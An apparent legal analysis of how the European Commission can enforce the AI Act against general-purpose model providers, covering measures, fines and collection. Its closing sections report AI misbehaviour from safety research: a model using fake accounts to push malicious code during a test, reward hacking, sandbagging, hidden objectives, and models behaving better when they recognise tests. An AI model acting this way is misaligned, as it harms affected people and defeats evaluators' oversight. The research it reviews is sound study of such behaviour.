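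These rules do not settle whether a US developer could lawfully show its weights to a foreign expert, since that depends partly on US law. Even good-faith security objections, for example to each expert's protocols, could delay the evaluation by weeks. The Commission can extend a deadline on a reasoned request but does not have to.

### Measures the Commission can request

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives three kinds of measure. The Commission may request a provider:

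- to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by completing its documentation or appointing a representative;
- to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" is misleadingly mild, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

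The provision on compliance leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer protects its weights badly, in breach of Article 55, the Commission can fine it. But to make the developer improve its security, the Commission would have to either evaluate the model and find a serious systemic risk, or threaten to take the model off the market. A provider that refuses access to its model therefore makes it harder for the Commission to order safeguards. The AI Office could still evaluate the public version of the model, but its evidence would be weaker.

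Market measures have no such condition. Like all measures under Article 93, they only have to be "necessary and appropriate". General principles of EU law still require them to be proportionate, so the Commission could hardly withdraw a model over a minor gap in its documentation. On 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents.

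The Act does not make it entirely clear what recalling a model would involve, because it defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means no longer supplying it, while recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it, or disabling it. A company that offers its model only through an API can do both by blocking European customers. Once a model's weights have been downloaded onto thousands of computers, its provider can stop offering them for download but cannot recall the copies.

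If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce such a risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can also make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The option is attractive to a foreign provider because it can propose safeguards it knows how to implement and avoid a public finding against it.

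The Act is less clear about what follows if the provider breaches a binding commitment. Article 101 does not list such a breach among the grounds for a fine. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed fining proceedings. To impose a fine, it would have to show that the provider infringed the Act itself, or request a measure that the provider then fails to comply with. For AI systems, the July 2026 amendment makes breach of a commitment directly punishable.

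### Whether the Commission can order urgent interim measures

A dangerous model could do harm while evaluations and hearings continue, so Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation provides for interim measures in urgent cases, such as keeping a model off the market.

The Act itself does not mention interim measures for models. This matters because an implementing regulation may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it, as the Court of Justice held in a 2014 case between the European Parliament and the Commission. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, such regulations serve to implement a law uniformly. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Act, whereas the Commission adopted the implementing regulation after a vote by a committee of member states.

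A provider challenging Article 5(3) could point to the two mandates on which the regulation rests. Article 92(6) of the Act covers detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) covers arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to fines. An urgent ban is neither an evaluation nor a fine, and the Commission would order it before any fining proceedings began. A ban also restricts a company's freedom to do business, and the Court has held that powers which seriously interfere with fundamental rights need a decision by the legislators. Both the Digital Services Act and the main competition regulation expressly provide for interim measures, so the legislators could have included a similar provision in the Act.

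The Commission has a good answer to some of this, because Article 93 already lets it request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model without first finishing an investigation. On this view, Article 5(3) only sets out how to use an existing power in an emergency. The Commission can also cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 case. The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission could order them because its power to end infringements might otherwise be used too late.

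*Camera Care* supports the Commission's position but does not settle the question, because the Court found the interim power in a law passed by the legislators, not in a regulation the Commission had written itself. The safest reading is that Article 5(3) allows only measures that Article 93 also allows. On that reading, an urgent request to suspend sales of a model would be fairly secure legally, but an order to rewrite the model's safeguards without an evaluation would not, because Article 93 requires an evaluation for that.

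Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but not for ignoring an interim order under Article 5(3), so a provider that ignored such an order could contest the fine as well as the order. Article 5(3) also sets no end date for interim measures, whereas those under the Digital Services Act must apply for a specified period. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by citing Article 93 as the legal basis in any urgent decision and setting an end date itself.

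### No power to enter premises or question staff

The Commission does not have the inspection and interview powers over providers of general-purpose AI models that it has under competition law and the Digital Services Act. In a competition case, its officials can arrive unannounced at a company's offices, copy files, seal rooms and ask employees to explain what they find. The Digital Services Act gives them similar powers over large platforms, including the power to demand explanations of algorithms. Both laws also let them interview people who consent.

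| Power | AI models | AI systems built on the provider's own model | Digital Services Act | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel answers to written questions | Yes | Yes, by decision | Yes, by decision | Yes, by decision |
| Demand access to the technology | Yes, including weights | Yes | Yes, including algorithms | No specific power |
| Inspect premises in the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
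| Question staff orally | No | During inspections | During inspections, or by consent | During inspections, or by consent |
| Order urgent measures | Only in the implementing regulation | Yes, as provisional measures | Yes | Yes |
| Impose daily penalties for refusal | No express power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Model access makes up for part of this gap. Here the AI Act goes further than the older laws, neither of which lists technical access in such detail. But testing a model shows what it does, and often reveals little about what its developer knew. Suppose a laboratory found before release that its model could help to plan a cyberattack, and released it anyway. The best evidence would be in internal test results and staff messages. If the Commission requests this information, the laboratory's own lawyers search for the documents, and the Commission may not know what is missing.

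The Commission also cannot compel other companies to supply missing information. Article 91 applies to the provider and its representative, whereas competition law and the Digital Services Act let the Commission require other businesses to answer questions. A cloud company that hosted the training run, or a firm that tested the model, can refuse to help, and confidentiality agreements may leave it little choice. However, Mätzler reports that the AI Office has a whistleblower tool, which could bring in documents that a provider left out.

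An inspection power would help less against a developer with no premises in the EU. EU officials cannot search an office in San Francisco or Hangzhou without the consent of the US or Chinese government, even if EU law allowed it. The inspection powers in EU competition law and the Digital Services Act have the same limit in practice.

The lack of an inspection power therefore matters most for US companies with large European offices. Inspectors in Dublin could question staff and ask them to open files on American servers that they normally use in their work. The engineers who trained the model might not be there, but inspectors could find emails from them. With a Chinese laboratory that has no European staff, the Commission would be in much the same position with or without an inspection power. It would have to request the documents in writing and would depend on the laboratory having a reason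 to send them.

### Wider powers over chatbots and other systems

The AI Office has the power to inspect the AI systems it supervises, which often include a US developer's own chatbot. National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border control, banking, critical infrastructure and the courts.

The original Act already let the AI Office request information, evaluate systems and inspect sites when one provider had made both the system and the model, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). The comparison of old and new wording in *Article 75*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows that the amendment made the AI Office exclusively responsible for these systems and extended the rule from a single provider to a whole corporate group. New Articles 75a to 75d set out the powers in detail.

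Under Article 75a, officials may enter the operator's business premises, examine and copy data, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. The premises must be "located in the Union". If the company resists, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not reconsider whether the investigation is needed.

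The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to a system, explain how it works and keep relevant data. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules.

Inspecting a developer's chatbot might offer a way round the missing inspection power for models, since the chatbot and model share engineers, files and often an office. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act as a whole, which includes the duties for models. If inspectors checking a chatbot's transparency found evidence that the developer had concealed a dangerous test result, this wording would seem to let them use that evidence.

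Article 75a ties inspections to the AI Office's tasks in supervising systems and requires officials to tell the company what they are investigating, so they could not organise an inspection for another purpose. Competition law is a likely model for how they may use what they find. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use documents from an inspection for an unrelated purpose, but may open a new inquiry to verify what it found by chance. If the same rule applied, the AI Office could follow up a chance discovery by requesting information under Article 91.

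The Commission also published draft procedural rules for these system cases on 12 October 2026, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The draft covers access to the Commission's evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines. Only outside advisers, not the company's own staff, would see the unredacted file. The July implementing regulation has a similar arrangement for models. The draft concerns Articles 75c and 75d, so it would not add an inspection power over models.

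### From a first request to a market measure

The example below shows how the AI Office could use its powers together. A US developer has a representative in the EU and offers a model with systemic risk. It gives incomplete answers, allows an evaluation and then refuses to add safeguards. The first date is the date of the AI Office's real requests, and everything after it is invented.

| Date | What the Commission does | What the provider can do |
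|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | Requests documents and safety test results by 21 September | Ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline |
| 5 October 2026 | Finds the answers insufficient and opens a structured dialogue | Explain its tests and safeguards, or decline to take part |
| 19 October 2026 | After consulting the Board, demands access to the model and its weights by 9 November, and appoints an expert | Object to the expert, ask for more time, or challenge the decision in court |
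| 14 December 2026 | Reports a serious concern about cyberattacks and opens another dialogue | Offer binding commitments |
| 11 January 2027 | Sets out the safeguards it intends to request | Comment, normally with at least ten working days to do so |
| 1 February 2027 | Requests the safeguards by 1 March | Comply, or challenge the request in court |
| 2 March 2027 | Announces that it intends to restrict the model | Comment again, with the same minimum period |
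| 22 March 2027 | Requests that the provider stop offering the model in the EU | Comply, or challenge the request and ask the court to suspend it |

The ten working days come from Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Model providers have the procedural rights in that article as well as those in the AI Act, according to the recital reproduced by Springlex. The Commission must state its reasons and tell the provider how to appeal. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.

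A provider has about two months to challenge a measure before the EU's General Court. The measure remains in force unless the court suspends it, and to get a suspension the provider must show urgency and a plausible legal argument. A company that would lose its European customers within days has a reasonable chance of showing urgency, but the court would weigh that loss against the danger from the model.

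Thirty weeks from the first letter to a market restriction would be fast. Real evaluations could take longer, and a careful Commission would probably extend some of the deadlines. The Commission could move faster if it suspected a systemic risk from the start, because it could then go straight to the evaluation. After a serious incident, it could also try interim measures, subject to the legal doubts already described.

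If the provider refuses access on 9 November, the Commission could still test the public version of the model, but it might not find enough evidence to request safeguards. It could request a market restriction on the grounds that nobody outside the company can check whether the model is safe. This would be a bold use of Article 93, and the provider would call it disproportionate. The Commission could also open fining proceedings for the refusal, give the provider its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply, and then impose a fine. The refusal would be easy to prove, since the Commission would need only its own decision and the date on which the provider failed to give access.

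## Fines and where they could be collected

A provider that withholds documents, denies access to its model or ignores a market measure risks a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. The Commission can impose one when the provider, intentionally or negligently, has:

- infringed the rules for general-purpose models;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or given incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
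- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

In the amended text that the European Commission publishes, the maximum fine on all four grounds is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The lower maximum that Christoph gives for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, probably comes from Article 99, which covers other breaches of the Act. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a vendor's guide, that article's lowest tier of fines applies to incorrect information given to national authorities or to the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

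Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine for breaking the rules and for supplying incorrect information, which removes one incentive to hide evidence. Under the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the maximum is 6% for breaking the rules but only 1% for supplying incorrect information, so a company with a serious breach to conceal might prefer the smaller fine.

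The Commission may also be able to impose several fines at once. On 5 December 2025, it fined the social media platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, in three parts of €45 million, €35 million and €40 million. It applied that Act's 6% limit to each infringement separately. Under the same approach, an AI developer that withheld documents, denied access and ignored a market measure could face three fines of up to 3% each. The developer would object that it had refused to cooperate only once. The total would also still have to be proportionate.

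Fines are likely to be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. In the X case, it treated the novelty of the law as a mitigating factor, and the first providers fined under the AI Act could ask for the same treatment.

### The maximum for three developers

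If T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the maximum for one fine is:

maximum fine = the higher of (0.03 × T) and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the fixed sum applies. The table uses approximate revenue for 2025, converted at that year's average rate of about $1.13 to the euro. OpenAI's figure comes from press reports, and the figures for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Shanghai developer MiniMax come from their published results.

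| Developer | Turnover in 2025 | In euros | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | €357 billion | €10.7 billion | €10.7 billion |
| OpenAI | $13 billion | €11.5 billion | €345 million | €345 million |
| MiniMax | $79 million | €70 million | €2.1 million | €15 million |

For MiniMax, the maximum fine is about a fifth of a year's revenue, a far larger share than for the two American companies. Article 99 caps fines for small companies and start-ups at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, but Article 101 has no such rule. A small laboratory would have to rely on the principle of proportionality, which Article 101 mentions.

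Delaying a decision can raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company, because the maximum depends on turnover in the year before the fine is imposed. If a developer's revenue tripled in 2026, the maximum would be three times as high in 2027 as in 2026.

The calculations also assume that the whole corporate group's turnover counts. The Digital Services Act makes this fairly clear by defining turnover through EU merger law, which adds up the revenue of companies under common control. Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the turnover of "providers". If a group made a small subsidiary the provider of its model, it could argue that only the subsidiary's revenue counted. The Commission would reply that a fine has to deter the group that makes the decisions, but the AI Act's wording supports counting group turnover less clearly than the Digital Services Act's does.

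### Why daily penalties matter

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that grows each day until a company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments once, where it lists what the European Commission must consider when fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". But it only empowers the Commission to impose fines, and no other article lets the Commission impose daily penalties on model providers. The Commission repeats the phrase in the time limits of its implementing regulation, which cannot create a penalty that the Act lacks. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke*, a 1984 case about farm subsidies, that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and the passing reference in Article 101 is unlikely to be enough.

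The Digital Services Act has an express power. Under Article 76, as Prighter reproduces it, the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a large platform supply information. If the same rule covered AI models, a developer with OpenAI's 2025 turnover could owe almost €1.6 million for each day it withheld a document. At the highest rate, the total would reach the AI Act's maximum fine after 219 days for any company with a turnover of at least €500 million:

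0.05 × (T ÷ 365) × days = 0.03 × T, so days = 0.6 × 365 = 219

If a developer refuses access to its weights because it fears what an evaluation would find, the Commission can fine it, and a longer refusal may justify a larger fine. But once the Commission has set the amount, further refusal doesn't increase it, so the developer can treat the fine as the price of keeping the weights private.

The Commission could then demand access again, with a new deadline, and fine the developer for the second refusal. That would put some pressure on the developer, but for each fine the Commission would have to issue preliminary findings, allow time for a reply and adopt a formal decision. Daily penalties avoid most of this repetition. In its decision on X, for instance, the Commission gave the company 60 working days to explain how it would change its "verified" badges and 90 to make the changes, and warned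 that daily penalties could follow if it missed either deadline.

### From preliminary findings to a court judgment

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can disregard anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes, and must be in an official EU language. The implementing regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, although companies can request one in competition cases.

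The provider must normally send its reply electronically, with a type of signature that meets EU standards. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as not received, but gives the sender a chance to correct the fault. A provider outside the EU, such as a laboratory in Hangzhou, would benefit from arranging a valid signature before the 21 days begin.

After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Only its named outside advisers can see the rest without redactions, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold some documents even from them. The advisers have a week to ask for a version of a document they can show their client.

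The X case is a rough guide to how long a fine may take. The Commission sent its first request for information in October 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the fine in December 2025, almost 26 months after the request. At that pace, the AI Office's requests of August 2026 would lead to a first fine in October 2028. A case about a plain refusal to answer should be quicker, because the Commission would not have to assess the model.

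The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time the case spends in court. If an infringement ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission sent a request on 1 February 2032, it would have until 1 February 2037. Further steps could extend that only to 1 March 2037.

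A provider cannot easily wait out these time limits by refusing to answer, because they do not start to run while the refusal continues. The provider might argue that the infringement was complete when the deadline for answering passed. Even then, the Commission could send another request and base a fine on the second refusal.

As with a market measure, the provider has about two months to challenge a fine in the General Court, and doing so does not suspend the duty to pay. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. X had three months to pay, or to provide a financial guarantee or provisional payment if it went to court. A bank guarantee makes collection simple because the bank pays if the company loses its case and refuses to pay. A company with no assets in the EU has less reason to provide one.

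Late payments accrue interest at the European Central Bank's main refinancing rate plus 3.5 percentage points. For the X fine, that came to 5.65%, or about €6.8 million a year on the full €120 million. Interest makes delaying payment more expensive, but it doesn't compel a provider to hand over documents.

### What the Commission can seize in the EU

Article 299 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* makes Commission decisions that impose a payment, including fines, enforceable in every member state, so the Commission does not have to sue for the money. A national authority attaches an enforcement order after checking only that the decision is authentic. The Commission then uses the country's ordinary debt-collection procedures. National courts can hear complaints about how it does so, but they cannot reconsider the fine.

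A Greek case shows both the speed of this procedure and its limits. In *Dimos Zagoriou* (Court of Justice, 2017), the Commission wanted to recover development aid from a municipal tourism company that had gone into liquidation. It sent a payment order, dated 31 August 2008, to the municipality instead, and moved to attach the municipality's bank account on 7 October. The bank paid €322,213.54. In 2013 an Athens court annulled the attachment because the municipality was the wrong debtor. The Court of Justice then held that national law decides whether the Commission can pursue anyone other than the person named in its decision, but that national law must not make recovery practically impossible or treat EU debts worse than similar domestic ones.

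Bank accounts are the easiest asset to seize, provided they belong to the company that the Commission has fined. Courts can also order someone who owes that company money to pay the Commission instead. If a Munich insurer owed a Californian developer €2 million for use of its model, a German court could redirect the payment. An app store or payment company in the EU may also owe money to a foreign developer, which could matter when collecting from a Chinese laboratory that has no EU office but sells subscriptions to Europeans.

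Large US developers often sell through an Irish subsidiary. An insurer with a €2 million bill would then owe the money to the subsidiary, and the Commission could not redirect it to pay a fine on the parent. But the Commission could look for money the subsidiary owed the parent, such as licence fees, loan repayments or dividends already declared. If the subsidiary regularly sent revenue to its parent in California, a court order could block some of those payments.

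The parent's shares in the subsidiary are another possible source of payment. Depending on national law, a court can place a charge on the shares or order their sale. A buyer might pay little for a sales company whose product came entirely from its former parent, but the threat of losing the European business could still push the parent to pay. Groups often make the shares harder to reach by placing other companies between the parent and the subsidiary. In the X group, two holding companies stood between the Irish company and X Corp. in the United States. If a fined parent owns its Irish subsidiary through another American company, it has no shares of its own in Ireland to seize.

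| Asset | Available to pay a fine on the foreign parent alone? |
|---|---|
| The parent's bank account in the EU | Yes |
| Payments that EU customers owe | Only if they owe them to the parent |
| Licence fees, loans and declared dividends that the subsidiary owes the parent | Yes |
| Shares in the EU subsidiary | Only if the parent holds them directly |
| The subsidiary's own money and equipment | Generally not |
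| EU trade marks | Yes, if the parent owns them |

Even a developer with no European office may own an EU trade mark, which creditors can seize. If the owner has no establishment in the EU, the Spanish courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over the seizure, because the EU's trade mark office is in Alicante. A court sale of a chatbot's name might raise little money, but the owner would want to avoid losing the name.

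A developer that expects a fine has time to move its assets, because the preliminary findings alone give it at least three weeks' notice and the AI Act does not let the Commission freeze accounts in advance. It can move cash quickly, but it cannot as easily avoid being owed money by European customers while it still sells to them.

### Whether a subsidiary has to pay for its parent

The Commission could avoid much of this searching if it could fine the European subsidiary together with its parent. In competition law it often can, because the rules apply to an "undertaking", which may consist of several companies that act as one economic unit.

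The leading case on parent liability is the Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009), about a cartel that fixed the price of an animal-feed vitamin. The Commission fined five companies in the Akzo Nobel group €20.99 million jointly, including a parent that had not taken part in the cartel. The Court upheld the decision, holding that the Commission may presume that a parent controls the conduct of a subsidiary it wholly owns. The parent must pay unless it shows that the subsidiary acted independently.

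*Akzo Nobel* makes a parent company pay for its subsidiary's infringement. A fine on a US model developer would usually raise the opposite problem, because the parent would have broken the rules while the subsidiary held the European assets. The Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) is closer to that situation. Sumal, a Spanish company, bought two Mercedes trucks while Daimler belonged to a price-fixing cartel. It sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary for €22,204.35, although the Commission's decision had named only the parent. The Court held that a subsidiary can be liable if it forms one economic unit with its parent and its business has a specific link to the infringement. Selling products the cartel covered would normally establish that link.

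An Irish company that sells subscriptions to its parent's chatbot would probably have such a link to a breach involving the underlying model. But *Sumal* concerned a customer's compensation, not a fine, and like *Akzo Nobel* it depended on the word "undertaking". Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines on "providers". The Act's definition, as the European Commission sets it out, covers people, public authorities, agencies and any "other body", but only if they develop a model or have one developed. An Irish sales company that did neither is hard to fit into that definition.

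The Commission has already tried to apply the word "provider" to a whole group. In the X case, under the Digital Services Act, it held the Irish company, two American holding companies and Elon Musk jointly liable for the fine. The Act does not define "provider", so the Commission relied on the word's ordinary meaning and the Act's purpose. It argued that the rules would not be effective if they did not reach the people who made the strategic decisions. It also pointed out that the Act bases fines on the turnover of an "undertaking".

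X.AI Holdings, one of the American companies, has challenged this reasoning. It argues that the economic-unit doctrine does not apply to the Digital Services Act and that the Commission failed to prove such a unit existed. It also objects to being fined for a period before its incorporation (EUR-Lex, *X.AI Holdings v Commission*, 2026). The US Justice Department has applied to support X's side in the General Court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

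If the Commission loses on this point, it will have little chance of fining a developer's whole group under the AI Act. If it wins, a developer can still point to the AI Act's own definition of a provider, and to Article 99, which uses "undertaking" to set some maximum fines. The Commission could reply that a group acting together is an "other body", but that phrase seems intended for organisations. A win would also not settle whether a subsidiary must pay its parent's fine, because the X decision concerned owners' liability for a company they controlled.

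The Commission's safer course is to fine the company that developed and released the model, then look for that company's European assets. It could also fine an EU subsidiary if it had evidence that the subsidiary had itself helped to develop the model and place it on the market. An ordinary sales contract would not be enough, and serving as its parent's authorised representative does not make a subsidiary liable.

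### Collecting from the United States and China

Article 299 does not apply outside the EU. To seize money in California, the Commission would need the help of an American court, and US courts do not normally collect foreign governments' fines. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that the courts of one country do not execute the penal laws of another. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong against the public rather than compensating a private person. A fine under Article 101 is meant to deter and goes into the EU budget, so it is clearly penal.

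Most US states, including California and Delaware, have adopted a uniform act on foreign money judgments. The 2005 version makes it fairly easy to enforce, for example, a French court's award of damages for breach of contract. But it excludes judgments for taxes, fines and other penalties. It also covers only court judgments, and the Commission is an administrative authority. If the General Court upheld the fine, the act still would not cover its judgment, because the debt would still be a fine.

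The act does not forbid a court to enforce an excluded judgment voluntarily, out of respect for a foreign legal system, but a court is very unlikely to do so without a treaty. When a French court threatened Yahoo with daily penalties for letting French users see auctions of Nazi memorabilia, a US federal appeals court doubted that any American court would enforce them. That 2006 case suggests that even if Article 101 included daily penalties, they would be hard to collect in the United States. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments does not help either, because it excludes administrative matters and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

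The result is similar in China, where the rules for recognising foreign judgments apply to court judgments and offer no clear way to enforce a foreign regulator's fine. Under China's Civil Procedure Law, a court can recognise a foreign judgment on the basis of a treaty or reciprocity, which broadly means that the other country's courts would recognise Chinese judgments. It must refuse if recognition would violate basic principles of Chinese law or harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. An EU court judgment upholding the fine would probably not change this, because the debt would still be a public penalty and no treaty between the EU and China provides for its collection.

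Hong Kong, where MiniMax has listed its shares, has a separate legal system. It follows the common-law rule against enforcing foreign penalties, so the Commission could not expect to collect there either.

A company with no assets in the EU can leave a fine unpaid for years, as the US facial-recognition company Clearview AI has done with several European privacy fines. If the fine is large and the developer is American, the US could also threaten the EU with trade retaliation, which might make the Commission slower to collect even where it legally could.

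A fine remains owed even if the Commission cannot collect it at once. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to enforce a fine after the decision becomes final, and each attempt to collect restarts the period. Unlike the period for imposing a fine, this one has no overall limit, so the Commission can keep the debt enforceable by trying to collect at least once every five years. If it did so, it could still collect from the bank account of a laboratory that ignored a fine in 2028 and opened a Paris office in 2040.

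## What technical research says about the access an evaluation needs

The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access, but the fine won't show whether the model is dangerous. A provider may also cooperate only in part, for instance by offering an API but withholding the model's weights and test records. How much this would limit the Commission's evaluation is partly a technical question.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access, who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, will miss some flaws and struggle to explain the ones they find. Much later work builds on this argument. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and the option of training the model further. "Outside-the-box" access means information about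 the training data, methods and internal tests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and stresses that such access works on any model and gives results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. The two papers are compatible, but a provider that wanted to keep its weights private would cite this one.

| Access | What it adds | Available for a closed model without cooperation? | Available for an open-weight model without cooperation? |
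|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Shows what the model does | Yes, with the provider's filters on | Yes |
| Internal reasoning | Shows some of the planning behind an answer | Often only a summary | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Show how close the model came to a different answer | Sometimes, in part | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Brings out hidden capabilities and tests how easily safeguards come off | Sometimes, within the provider's limits | Yes |
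| Weights and activations | Let evaluators examine and alter the model's workings | No | Yes |
| Training data, unreleased versions, internal logs | Show how the provider made and tested the model | No | Rarely |

### Testing through an API

Black-box tests can uncover serious problems. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer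 to approve malicious code.

AISI observed all this from the model's actions, without inspecting its weights. But it tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. An evaluator with an ordinary subscription tests the model and its filters together, so if a filter blocks a request, the evaluator learns little about what the model would do for someone who got past the filter.

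The number of runs matters too. If a model does something harmful in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs. If the model had behaved well in all 43 of AISI's runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still have been almost 7%. The Commission's power to set minimum speeds for access is useful because evaluators may need thousands of runs.

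More runs do not help if the model behaves better because it can tell it is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be noticing the test. Good behaviour would be reassuring in the first case and worrying in the second, but a transcript of the model's actions would look the same in both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may notice tests more often than it believes.

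### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Some developers show customers only a summary of it, partly so that competitors cannot train on the full text.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measured how much access to a model's full reasoning text helps in detecting cheating. During training, one of the company's models had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A second model, used to detect the cheating, caught 60% of cases when it saw only the first model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

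Access to a model's reasoning can also help evaluators tell whether it has recognised a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules. Its rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%, but it also referred to being tested more often in its reasoning. The model misbehaved less when the researchers altered its reasoning to conclude that it was in a test, and more when they altered it to conclude the opposite. Part of the improvement was therefore due to the model recognising the tests, which an evaluator who saw only its outputs would have had no way to discover.

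A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, though. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Evaluators should treat a suspicious plan in the reasoning as useful evidence, but its absence as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

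Token probabilities are the odds a model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. They can reveal when a model that refused a dangerous request came close to answering it. But they can be faked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that models hiding their abilities were harder to catch after being trained to copy the probabilities of a genuinely weaker model.

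### Finding capabilities that a model hides

That experiment is the most direct test of how much each kind of access helps. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during an evaluation, and scored at least ten percentage points worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give any of the five distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

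A "blue team" of the same size had to find the sandbaggers. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. The probes did better than the transcripts and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered false alarms.

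The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. The team used this method to find the sandbagger it had missed, but its final score was still only two out of five because the same training sometimes improved honest models too.

Fine-tuning access would help the AI Office much more in measuring what a model can do than in proving that it had been hiding its abilities. Measuring capability usually matters more, since a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous whether or not it was sandbagging. However, the blue team took its correct answers for fine-tuning from a stronger model, and an office testing the most capable model available would need human experts to write them.

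Taylor and colleagues also warn that they built the sandbagging in deliberately. Training may undo a password lock more easily than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. They used one blue team, and their base model, Meta's Llama 3.3, is far weaker than the models of late 2026. The result is good evidence that black-box tests can fail badly, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

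### Finding planted objectives

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the automated scoring used in its training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one with only API access failed.

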